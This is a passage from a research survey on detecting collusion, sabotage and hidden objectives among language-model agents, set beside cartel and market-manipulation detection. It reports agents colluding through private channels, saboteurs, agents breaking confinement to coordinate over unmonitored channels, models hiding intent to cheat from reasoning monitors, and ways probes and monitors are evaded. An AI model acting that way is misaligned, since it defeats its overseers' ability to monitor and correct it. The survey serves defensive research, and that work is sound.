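| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
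| Models whose conversation rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the private channel had no effect, the coalition advantage would still rise by chance in about half the models. It would rise in 11 or more about a third of the time, and in 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The left-hand column may therefore partly reflect chance, although it seems to show models colluding in their actions while saying little about it, and Nakamura and colleagues describe it as mostly hidden collusion.

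Their own statistical tests point to the opposite conclusion. Without an instruction to collude, the private channel raised the conversation rating by an average of 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so it reliably made the agents' conversations look more collusive. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero, so the channel may have had no real effect on what the agents did.

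GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. With 50 pairs of runs instead of 10, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the extra runs because its first result had been high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

Some of the talk may also have been innocent. In one private message, an agent claims a task that suits it and advises its partner to choose a different one to avoid duplicating work. Models that wrote longer, more cooperative messages, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, received higher ratings than terse ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, and the experiment could not fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

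Agents told to collude did not always succeed. Kimi K2 agents planned together on the software tasks but gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose before everyone else. They did not take the better choices available to them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the rise in the conversation rating did not correlate significantly with the rise in coalition advantage, with or without the instruction to collude.

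Exposing agents' private plans to collude can still prevent the collusion. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

#### Sabotage and quiet advantage

The hospital experiments come closest to testing for agents that do harm without gaining from it. Nakamura and colleagues gave some agents one of three instructions: to benefit themselves without reducing the team's reward, to benefit themselves regardless of the effect on the team, or to damage the team even if they harmed themselves too.

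When the group included the agent that controlled the shared supplies, saboteurs, which damaged the team at their own expense, raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Agents that pursued their own benefit, with or without regard for the team, left it between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as an honest team. They usually gained an advantage over the other agents, which was visible in coalition advantage but not in overall regret. Groups without control of the supplies could do less damage. Saboteurs in these groups raised overall regret to between 0.13 and 0.20 when running on GPT models, and only to 0.07 when running on Kimi K2.

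These measurements depend on knowing which agents to compare. Nakamura and colleagues selected the colluders themselves, but a real observer would have to search for them. Their method compares the agents' choices with what would have been best for the team. It infers collusion from behaviour and does not establish intent. *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability* looks for evidence in the agents' activations instead.

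Traders in a market have no shared objective from which to measure regret, and every honest competitor tries to do better than its rivals. A positive coalition advantage might therefore mean only that two traders are skilled. To show collusion, an observer would need evidence that the two favoured each other, such as a high marginal impact score, and would still have to rule out the kind of accidental favouritism that made the collusion table misleading in poker.

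## Reading the messages, reasoning and activations of language-model agents

Agents built on language models leave more evidence than a trader or a poker player, who seldom explains a move and might not explain it truthfully. These agents discuss their plans in ordinary language, answer questions and often write out their reasoning before they act. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations. This evidence might distinguish agents whose actions look the same, such as a selfish agent and a spiteful one that both choose the most profitable option.

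An observer's access to the messages, reasoning and activations of language-model agents depends on who runs the agents. Everyone in a conversation sees the public messages. Usually only the operator sees the written reasoning, and only someone who runs the model on their own computers can see the activations.

### Public messages in a game of deception

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, tested how much public messages reveal about a hidden objective. A language model played all eight players in the party game Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves and six belong to the Village team, which does not know who the Werewolves are. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, a Village player called the Seer learns one player's role, and another called the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors debate for up to eight speaking turns and then vote in secret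 on whom to exile. The Village wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half the surviving players.

In the game Werewolf, the werewolves have to lie to win, so players expect deception. This makes the game more like a market than the cooperative teams in most detection experiments are.

Fauchard and colleagues secretly changed one player's objective without changing its role. A selfish player tried only to survive, whichever team won, while a saboteur tried to make its own team lose. The researchers tested four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini) and four roles, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

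The Village won about 71 per cent of games when no player's objective was changed. Making one member of the Village team selfish lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, though many of the individual falls may be due to chance because 30 games is a small sample. A selfish player made a statistically significant difference in only one of the twelve combinations of model and Village role, the Doctor running on Qwen, whereas a saboteur did so in all twelve. Saboteurs did the most damage as the Seer, whose word the others trust, and in one case cut the Village's win rate by 57 points. For example, the Village won 70 per cent of games when an ordinary Villager running on Qwen was loyal, 73 per cent when it was selfish and 33 per cent when it was a saboteur.

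The Doctor's choices at night also changed. The table shows how often Doctors used their protection on themselves.

| Doctor's objective | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the Village | 6% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| Survive | 38% | 70% | 24% | 33% |
| Make the Village lose | 17% | 60% | 16% | 21% |

In all four models, the selfish Doctor differed more from the loyal Doctor than the saboteur did. A detector of unusual self-protection would therefore flag selfish Doctors before saboteurs.

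#### Reasoning, speech and votes

Fauchard and colleagues converted the players' private reasoning and public remarks into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and used an algorithm to sort the texts into three groups. For private reasoning, the groups largely matched the players' three objectives in every model, except that loyal and selfish Werewolves were hard to tell apart, because a Werewolf can only survive to the end if its team wins. Public remarks overlapped heavily across objectives, and how often a player spoke did not reliably indicate its objective either.

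Public speech did change slightly on average. Loyal Seers revealed their role in about 36 per cent of their remarks, selfish Seers in 20 per cent and saboteurs in 22 per cent. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted only certain phrases. Taken at face value, they can be put into the earlier rule for likelihood-ratio tests. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, an observer using this clue alone would need roughly 100 remarks to tell a saboteur from a loyal Seer and nearly 3,800 to tell a saboteur from a selfish one, which is more than any game of Werewolf provides.

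Saboteurs voted very differently from loyal players, but the other players voted to exile them about as often as before. The votes were secret, so only the operator of the game could have used this difference as evidence.

Fauchard and colleagues then gave each player, twice a day, a description of the two hidden objectives and asked it to name anyone who seemed to be pursuing one of them. In every setting, the unaltered players named nobody in more than 90 per cent of their answers. The question was hard because a Werewolf also lies to the Village, so the players had to decide whether a suspicious remark came from an ordinary opponent or from a traitor on their own side.

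### Questioning the agents

An observer who learns little from listening can ask questions. Xie and colleagues, who planted covert agents in teams running on GPT-4o-mini, built a detector called AgentXposed that does this. It uses only the task, the agents' public roles and what they say, and it works in three stages:

1. A language model reads each agent's early messages and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits.
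2. It updates the scores as the discussion continues. If an agent's scores have moved by more than 1 point on average, the detector starts an inquiry.
3. It questions every agent in the team, basing each question on the previous answers, and identifies the covert agent by how far its scores have moved.

Suppose an agent's six scores start at 7, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 6 and later become 4, 5, 7, 5, 7 and 6. The scores change by 3, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1.17, so the inquiry begins. The questions follow the Reid technique, a method American police use to interrogate suspects.

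Xie and colleagues tested the detector on discussions of general-knowledge questions. The table gives its results for the four covert behaviours described earlier.

| Covert behaviour | Precision, teams of equals | Recall, teams of equals | Precision, layered teams | Recall, layered teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a worse solution | 82% | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| Presenting invented facts | 78% | 68% | 79% | 68% |
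| Steering towards a different problem | 78% | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| Causing delay | 76% | 56% | 78% | 64% |

Cruder attacks were easier to catch. When the researchers made agents state plain falsehoods or gave them openly manipulative personalities, recall reached 95 per cent in teams run by a coordinator. Delay probably escaped detection so often because a delaying agent says nothing wrong. Persistently arguing for worse answers was the easiest covert behaviour to detect. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because multiple-choice questions have one correct answer, so an agent that keeps defending a wrong one stands out. Agents in a market rarely face questions with known answers.

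#### Personality traits in language models

The six traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality. Xie and colleagues chose it because one of its traits, Honesty-Humility, predicts deceitful and exploitative behaviour in people. This link is doubtful for language models. All the agents in these tests ran on the same model, so differences in their trait scores came from their instructions and the conversation, not from lasting differences in character.

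Xie and colleagues also tried two other personality models. HEXACO did best throughout, but not by much. For agents that argued for worse solutions in layered teams, recall was 78 per cent with HEXACO and 71 per cent with the Myers-Briggs typology, which psychologists have long criticised. The published percentages fit a test with 80 covert agents, in which case HEXACO would have caught only five more than Myers-Briggs. If such different theories work almost equally well, most of the method's success may come from watching for changes and asking follow-up questions. A fair test of the personality theory would compare the method with a judge that asked similar questions without scoring traits.

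The method also depends on drift, so it may miss an agent that is hostile from its first message. An honest agent that takes on a new role mid-project may drift a long way, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fixed roles.

People can score low on Honesty-Humility because they are greedy or deceitful. In a system of self-interested agents, honest competitors could therefore all score low on the one trait that is supposed to identify the adversary.

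### How far to trust written reasoning

In the Werewolf experiment, written reasoning seemed a much better source than speech, perhaps partly because the players' instructions stated their objectives and the players often repeated them in their reasoning. One selfish Villager's reasoning begins, "My sole objective is survival." The algorithm that grouped the reasoning by objective may partly have been grouping these restatements. An agent that acquired its objective in another way might have written less about it.

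Written reasoning is also just more text from the model, and it may omit things that affected the answer. Training can make it less complete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model largely stopped writing about that intention but kept cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how well the training worked.

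Baker, Huizinga and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. The same applies to an operator who monitors agents for hostility. If the operator trains the agents to stop writing hostile thoughts, they may learn to omit the thoughts but behave as before. The operator can still read the reasoning and respond to it, for example by blocking an action, without using it as a training signal.

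Reasoning that nobody has trained against can help investigators reconstruct an agent's motive afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the evidence in its report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe how the agents, which were supposed to be confined, exploited a software flaw to open unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate. They attribute the agents' conduct to goals that OpenAI had set to test their abilities. An observer who saw only the break-in could easily have taken it for an attempt to hurt Hugging Face.

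Sometimes agents' reasoning shows no sign of collusion even when their behaviour suggests it. Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents accept or reject each other's work. A software fault cut the agents' messages too short for a proper check, but agents often accepted the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. A language model searched the agents' justifications and reflections for signs of an understanding between them, and found them in only 2 of those 229 rounds. The agents may have colluded without writing it down, or they may simply have judged badly. Rose and colleagues say further analysis is needed to tell which.

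### Probes

Activations do not depend on what an agent chooses to write. Researchers usually interpret them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them.

While a model writes a message, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers collect these lists from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest. They rescale the numbers so that all of them vary by similar amounts, then find the direction **d** that best separates the two groups. A new agent's score is

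s = **z** · **d**,

where **z** is its rescaled list of activations and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the lists had only two numbers and **d** were (0.8, 0.6), an agent with activations of (1.5, 0.5) would score 1.5, and one with (−0.5, 0.5) would score −0.1. The first agent would look more like a colluder.

#### From single agents to groups

Rose and colleagues applied probes to groups of agents. Their benchmark, NARCBench, contains 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. They ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who were told to steer the vote and had a private channel for planning. They kept only the runs in which the colluders coordinated and succeeded.

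Even with a score for each agent, the observer does not know which agents might be working together. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight. Rose and colleagues therefore tried five ways of combining the group's activations into a single number. One takes the highest score in the group. Another takes the average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two. For scores of 3.0, 2.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the first gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.5.

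Each rule is a likelihood-ratio test for a different situation. Taking the highest score suits a coalition with one conspicuous member, and comparing the top and bottom pairs suits a coalition whose two members look equally suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every situation.

They trained the probes on the committees and then applied them unchanged to seven new settings. Six were different kinds of work, such as reviewing code, promoting shares and framing news stories. The seventh was a blackjack game in which one player secretly signalled the state of the cards to another through casual conversation. The table shows the AUC of the best of the five methods for each model.

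| Model | Committees | Other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is the most impressive, because language models that read the conversations did badly. Even when given examples from the committees, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

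An operator should expect worse results than the table shows, because the table gives the best method for each case and an operator has to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS-20B in blackjack, comparing the top and bottom pairs gave an AUC of only 0.40, while a method based on the similarity of the agents' activations gave 0.99. A method with a high AUC can also perform poorly at strict thresholds. In the six other kinds of work, the best method on Llama caught only 38 per cent of collusion at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the best AUC for those six kinds of work was 0.64.

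The probes, which were trained on agents instructed to collude, transferred poorly to agents that colluded without instruction. In the experiment where agents approved work they could not check, the best of the five methods had an AUC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing.

#### Distance from normal activations

*When Agents Go Rogue* takes the approach of predicting normal behaviour, so it does not need examples of hostile agents. Its detector, AcMAS, averages the activations of agents known to be honest, after scaling each list to the same length. It then measures how far a new agent's activations **h** point away from that average **μ**:

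δ = 1 − (**h** / |**h**|) · **μ**.

The detector flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. In tests on five sets of tasks, its recall was 92 to 95 per cent and its false alarm rate was 4 to 7 per cent. Detectors that analysed the pattern of messages between agents did much worse, especially when the agents did not act in fixed rounds.

The attacks in these tests planted misinformation in an agent's instructions, its memory or the output of its software tools, so the compromised agents read different text from the honest ones. In one published example, the attacker also had a different standing instruction, to convince the others of its answer. Activations depend on everything a model has read, so an honest agent with unusual instructions might have had activations just as far from the average.

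A change of task had this effect. When the average came from agents answering common-sense questions, the detector flagged every honest agent that was using software tools. Adding 100 examples of honest tool use to the original 100 did not help. With 200 added, the false alarm rate fell to 16 per cent, and with 300, to 7 per cent. Computing a new average from scratch would have been quicker, since 50 to 100 examples are enough. But the operator has to notice that the task has changed and have examples from agents known to be honest.

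### What collusion probes respond to

Both NARCBench and AcMAS compare agents that differ in several ways at once. In NARCBench, a colluder is instructed to collude, has the goal described in that instruction, and acts on it, while none of this is true of an honest agent. A probe that separates the two groups perfectly might be responding to any of these differences. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) investigate which differences probes respond to in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*.

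One experiment reused the NARCBench committees of three to eight members and added a new kind of agent, the decliner. A decliner receives the same instruction to collude and the same private invitation as a colluder, but its instructions also say that it has decided not to take part, and it refuses in the private channel. A detector that recognises collusion should flag colluders but not decliners.

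The published detectors could not separate colluders from decliners. The NARCBench probe had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, and Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88 per cent of the colluders and 85 per cent of the decliners. Both detectors were responding mainly to the presence of the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with decliners among the honest examples. It separated colluders from decliners perfectly, but this result was misleading too, because the probe relied largely on the extra sentence about declining. When they removed the instruction and the private exchange from the text the model processed and measured the activations again, the AUC fell to 0.61.

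#### Evidence of a decision

Mohsin and Rahman gave a set of agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude, to find out whether activations contain information about the decision itself. They trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. Because the instructions were identical, the probe could not use them to tell the two groups apart.

They also ran the opposite test. They used further training to give some agents' models the goal of colluding, so that no instruction mentioned it. The table compares all these tests.

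| Groups compared | What the probe could respond to | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal or decision | Close to 1.00 |
| Colluders and decliners, published probe | Goal, decision or the note about declining | 0.46 |
| Colluders and decliners, retrained probe | Goal, decision or the note about declining | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instructions removed | What the agents wrote | 0.61 |
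| Agents that chose to join or refuse, with the instructions removed | The decision | 0.73 |
| Agents trained to collude and honest agents, no instruction | Goal, decision or traces of the training | 0.995 |

The AUC of 0.73 is the best evidence that a probe can detect a decision to collude. It is well above chance but too weak for routine use, because at a 1 per cent false alarm rate this probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts. The result for agents trained to collude looks much stronger, and the probes recognised them even from messages written before any of them had argued publicly for the coalition's option. But the extra training may have changed their activations in ways unrelated to collusion, so a probe could have been detecting the training. Mohsin and Rahman draw conclusions only where several of these comparisons agree.

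#### Votes and silence

The timing of an evaluation can also make a detector look better than it is. NARCBench scores each discussion after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman show that a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.990 at that point, but detects nothing before the vote. They recommend scoring every attempt before the vote, including failed ones, because an alarm after a successful manipulation comes too late to prevent it.

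Comparisons between probes and text-based monitors need similar care. In 57 per cent of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's option before the vote, so a monitor that reads only the public discussion cannot catch them. The best such monitor Mohsin and Rahman built caught 5 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. A probe can easily beat this, but the difference mostly reflects how little the colluders said in public.

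Mohsin and Rahman used a probe that responds mainly to instructions to raise an alarm during the conversation, in the round when the instruction arrived. The probe caught 93 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Such an alarm could still help an operator who wants to know whether somebody has slipped a malicious instruction to an agent, but it would not show whether the agent obeyed.

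#### Probes and selfish agents

These experiments test whether an agent is colluding, not whether it is hostile or merely selfish. Rose and colleagues label the collusive action "self-interested" and the honest one "socially beneficial". A probe trained on that contrast might flag every trader in a market, because all of them act in self-interest. Mohsin and Rahman's control groups include agents that openly state a preference, which comes closer to honest competition. A test for markets would also need agents that do the same harm as the adversary but purely for profit.

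In principle, an observer could use activations to distinguish two agents that act the same way. In the earlier choice among x, y and z, a selfish agent and a moderately spiteful one both pick y. If the spiteful agent's model represents the others' losses as a goal, a probe might find that representation. But an indifferent agent also picks y without wishing to harm anyone, so a probe would have no hostile goal to find. An observer would have to measure the harm to detect that kind of adversary.

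A probe could still help establish what such an agent knew. If its activations showed that it had recognised how much y would harm the others, the choice would be intentionally adversarial in Rehák and colleagues' sense, even without malice.

### Agents run by different organisations

Rose and colleagues list the settings in which an observer can expect to see activations: a company's own team of agents, safety tests before release, open models that an organisation runs itself, and the computers of firms that provide closed models. Self-interested agents often belong to different organisations, as when one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with another firm's sales agent. Each firm can inspect its own agent but has good commercial reasons not to let the other firm inspect it. An outside observer then has only the messages, the actions and perhaps an estimate of the payoffs.

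There is a strict limit on what any detector can do with such a record. Let p(r) be the probability that an honest agent produces the record r, and q(r) the probability that an adversary does. Then

recall − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |q(r) − p(r)|,

where the sum covers every possible record. The reason is simple. A detector's recall is the sum of q over the records it flags, and its false alarm rate is the sum of p over the same records. The difference is greatest if the detector flags exactly those records that an adversary is more likely to produce, and the right-hand side is the difference in that case. If it equals 0.05, a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate can catch at most 6 per cent of adversaries, however sophisticated it is. If it equals zero, the detector flags adversaries exactly as often as honest agents.

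The right-hand side can be zero because a rational adversary may act in the same way as a purely selfish population. It can also be zero for messages when agents communicate covertly. Mohsin and Rahman cite theoretical work showing that agents can, in principle, hide information in text that is statistically identical to ordinary text, so no monitor that reads only the text can detect it.

Dividing the record between organisations can also make detection impossible. In the earlier rock, paper, scissors example, each colluder's moves looked random, so two organisations that each saw only one player would find nothing suspicious unless they combined their records. Language-model agents create the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which an attack spread across several agents got past monitors that checked one agent at a time, unless the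 defender knew which agents belonged together. Competing firms may be unwilling to share the records that would reveal such an attack.

Hidden messages do harm only by changing what an agent does, so an observer who cannot read them can still study the agent's actions. The blackjack colluders, for example, hid their signals in table talk, but the player who received the signals placed bets that followed the state of the cards. Rose and colleagues used this pattern to confirm that the collusion had worked. An outsider could look for the same pattern without access to the models. But finding it would not prove collusion, because a skilled player who counted cards without help would bet the same way.

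## False alarms, and adversaries that adapt to the test

An honest card counter who bets like a colluder may trigger a false alarm. When adversaries are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the detector is accurate.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are adversarial, and a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 9 of the adversarial agents and about 50 of the 990 others. Only 9 of the 59 flagged agents, or 15 per cent, are adversarial. AcMAS, the detector that measures how far an agent's activations are from normal, had about the same recall and false alarm rate in its tests.

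Cutting the false alarm rate would improve the result more than raising recall, as the same calculation in odds shows. Before the test, the odds that a given agent is adversarial are 1:99. A flag multiplies these odds by recall divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.9/0.05, or 18. Perfect recall would raise this factor only to 20. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 180, and 65 per cent of the flagged agents would then be adversarial.

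A second test with the same error rates would raise precision from 15 to 77 per cent if the observer acted only on agents that failed both. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Two tests that react to unusual trading will tend to flag the same unusual but honest traders.

An experiment can overstate a detector's precision if adversaries are far more common in it than in real life. When Xie and colleagues tested their detector on covert agents that argued for worse solutions, its best precision was 84 per cent. That is consistent with 62 correct accusations and 12 wrong ones in 80 discussions, each of which included a covert agent. If only 1 discussion in 100 included a covert agent, and the detector made wrong accusations at the same rate whether or not one was present, about 5 per cent of its accusations would be correct.

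An observer of a live system can sometimes estimate a test's precision without knowing who is guilty. Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 Japanese construction firms for bid-rigging. If all the firms had been competing, 5 per cent would have crossed the threshold on one of the tests by chance, but 15 per cent did, so at most about a third of those flags were false alarms. Among the 240 firms with the most extreme results, the estimated share of false alarms was about 2 per cent. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the theory that predicts how often competitive firms fail the test.

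### Searching for guilty pairs

A search for collusion has to examine pairs of agents, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. If five pairs were colluding and the detector caught them all, only one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The observer can set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of flagging even one innocent pair to at most 1 per cent, the false alarm rate for each pair must be about 1 in 50 million. By the earlier rule for likelihood-ratio tests, this requires a record only about four times as long as a 1 per cent rate does. For the pair who secretly coordinated at rock, paper, scissors, the observer would need about 77 rounds instead of 20. But the two agents must play all those rounds with each other, and in a large system most pairs seldom meet.

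A longer record and a stricter threshold reduce only the false alarms that arise by chance. In the poker experiment by Mazrooei and colleagues, the accidental colluders favoured each other without any agreement, so more hands would have made them look more suspicious.

### Innocent agents with long-term plans

Some innocent agents do real damage at first. Rehák and colleagues, for example, describe agents that accept a temporary loss to improve the whole system.

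Suppose an agent that runs a shared depot closes it for three rounds of repairs, and each of those rounds loses the agent 5 and the others a combined 20. In every later round, the agent gains 1 and the others gain a combined 10. An observer who considers only the first three rounds will see the agent give up 15 to reduce social welfare by 75, which is irrationally adversarial. The cumulative effect on social welfare turns positive in the tenth round, but the agent doesn't break even until the eighteenth. It would therefore take longer to clear the agent by testing whether it was serving its own interest than by testing whether it was doing harm.

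A saboteur could close the depot and claim to have the same plan. An observer can ask the depot agent for a forecast and check it, since an honest agent should expect the others to start gaining in round 4, but by then a saboteur will have done three rounds of damage.

### Telling suspected cartels about the test

Adversaries can also change their behaviour once they know what a detector looks for. Kawai and Nakabayashi studied this by telling suspected bid-riggers about their test.

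The firms were competing for contracts from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which holds about 9,000 auctions a year. Each firm submits a price and a proposal, and the ministry scores the proposal for quality. The firm with the highest ratio of quality to price wins, provided its price is not above a secret reserve price.

The test adapts the earlier comparison of narrow winners and narrow losers. If firms are competing, the two groups should have the same average price. A cartel can fail this test when it assigns a contract to a firm with a weak proposal, because partners with better proposals have to ask for much higher prices to make sure they lose. The test seemed to work on Nippo, a paving company that the competition authority prosecuted for rigging other auctions. In the ministry auctions that Nippo entered before the investigation, narrow losers' prices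 were on average 3.7 per cent higher than narrow winners'. Afterwards, the difference was 0.2 per cent. A companion test compares the ratios of quality to price of firms with almost the lowest price.

1,143 firms failed at least one of the two tests. Kawai and Nakabayashi inspected a graph of each firm's results and kept the 242 firms whose graphs looked clearly uncompetitive. They later dropped two and sorted the remaining 240 into 26 groups of firms that often bid in the same auctions. They matched the groups into 13 similar pairs and randomly chose one group from each.

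In February 2019 they posted letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups. Each letter explained the test, compared the firm's bids with Nippo's and asked whether such tests could help the firm comply with competition law. The other firms received no letter. The table shows how the results changed for the firms that had failed each test.

| | Informed firms, before | Informed firms, after | Other firms, before | Other firms, after |
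|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of narrow losers compared with winners | +2.0% | +0.3% | +1.9% | +1.4% |
| Quality-to-price ratio of firms just above the lowest price, compared with the lowest-priced firm | −3.0% | −0.1% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

After the letters, neither test could distinguish the informed firms as a group from competitive ones. To check whether the letters had caused this, Kawai and Nakabayashi repeated the comparison for every other possible outcome of their random draw. On the price test, the informed firms' improvement relative to the others was more extreme than in about 95 per cent of these alternatives. On the companion test, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their 2023 draft reported stronger evidence on the price test, significant at the 1 per cent level, but measured the change differently. The 2024 version says only that the test became less able to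 reject competition.

#### Signs that the collusion continued

Prices usually fall when a cartel breaks up, but winning bids stayed at about 95 per cent of the reserve price, and the winners' proposals did not improve. However, the losers in the informed groups more often bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality score or none at all, so these firms no longer appeared as narrow losers, and the cartels could pass the price test without lowering their prices.

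The 2023 draft also found that, even after the letters, informed firms that narrowly won tended to have less unfinished work than those that narrowly lost, as one would expect if they were taking turns. Kawai and Nakabayashi could not completely rule out that some collusion had ended, but concealment fits the evidence better.

This way of evading the test is itself detectable, because bids that cannot win are a well-known sign of collusion. To pass the test without such bids, a cartel would probably have to lower its winning bids. Kawai and Nakabayashi therefore recommend combining several tests, which can make collusion less profitable even when cartels adapt. But if failing any one test is enough to be flagged, each added test increases false alarms, so every test needs a stricter threshold.

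The result may depend on who learns of the suspicions. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast the construction firms they studied with Nasdaq dealers and with banks that reported false interest rates. The dealers and banks changed their behaviour soon after newspapers reported the suspicions, whereas the construction firms received a private letter from researchers and faced no publicity or immediate threat of prosecution.

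### A manipulator against a detector

The cartels adapted once to a fixed test, but in *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) let both the spoofer and the detector keep adapting in a simulated stock market. They trained a neural network to distinguish a spoofer's orders from a market maker's. A second network then altered the spoofer's orders just enough that the detector classified them as a market maker's. Wang and Wellman retrained the detector on the altered orders and repeated the process. They also put each set of altered orders back into the simulated market to measure how much it still moved prices.

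| Trader's orders | Effect on prices, compared with original spoofing | Profit | Detection rate before retraining | Detection rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 100% | 411 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 50% | 362 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 30% | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 22% | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| No spoofing | 0% | 324 | – | – |

Each disguise almost always fooled the detector until Wang and Wellman retrained it, and never did afterwards. Each also weakened the manipulation. The disguised orders were smaller or less visible, and more of them led to unwanted trades. From the second disguise on, the spoofer earned no more than it would have without spoofing, so a trader who cared only about profit would have had no reason to continue. A trader who wanted to distort prices might have continued, but the third disguise had little more effect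 than a market maker's orders, which scored 15 per cent on the same measure.

A real manipulator might do better than the second network, which had to keep the orders similar to the original ones but was not trained to make money or move prices. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a better disguise might preserve more of the effect. The simulation also supplied their detector with correctly labelled examples of each new disguise, which a regulator facing a new tactic would not have at first. Wang and Wellman suggest generating likely disguises in advance and training detectors on them.

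### Tests that are harder to evade

An adversary can easily evade a detector that looks for the form of an attack if it can change that form and keep the gain. *I See You! Robust Measurement of Adversarial Behavior* (Ankile, Ferreira and Parkes, 2023) discusses an example from cryptocurrency exchanges, where a participant called a sequencer decides the order of waiting trades. In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it.

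Suppose the price starts at 100, rises by 1 for every unit bought and falls by 1 for every unit sold. The attacker buys 10 units, which raises the price to 110. The victim buys 10, which raises it to 120. The attacker then sells 10, and the price returns to 110. The victim pays an average of 115 a unit instead of 105, and the attacker gains the difference, 100 in total.

Most detectors look for two trades of the same size in opposite directions by the same sender. Ankile and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade this rule by selling from a new account, which costs almost nothing to open, or by splitting the sale in two.

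Their own measure compares the price path under the order the sequencer chose with the paths under other possible orders of the same trades. In the example, the price would never have passed 110 if both of the attacker's trades had come before the victim's. Using a new account or splitting the sale would not change this comparison. Finding the best order is too slow when there are many trades, so the measure uses an approximation.

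Ankile and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, a large exchange of this kind. Some groups of trades came from an auction for the right to choose their order, which gives the winner a strong incentive to manipulate. A fairly small sample was enough to show that these groups scored significantly differently from ordinary ones, though this does not prove that any particular group contained an attack. They had not yet worked out when a more profitable attack always scores at least as high as a less profitable one. When that condition holds, an adversary can lower its score only by accepting less profit.

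#### Tests that help cartels

A badly chosen test can make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, illustrated here with invented numbers. Two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts worth up to 100, and each values money in the next round at 40 per cent of money now. If they collude, each earns an average of 50 a round, which makes colluding worth at most 50/(1 − 0.4), or about 83, to each firm. Undercutting the partner once earns almost 100, so the cartel collapses even without a regulator.

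Now suppose a regulator investigates both firms whenever the winning bid changes suddenly, because such a change may mark the beginning or end of a cartel. A firm that undercuts its partner will start a price war, trigger an investigation and risk a fine. If the fine is large enough, neither firm will undercut the other, and the cartel will survive.

Ortner and colleagues avoid this problem with asymptotically safe tests. As the record grows, the chance that a competitive firm fails such a test approaches zero, whatever the other firms do. A firm counts as competitive if it plays a best response in every auction. A cartel member that starts competing will therefore pass, so its partners can no longer use the threat of an investigation to deter it from competing.

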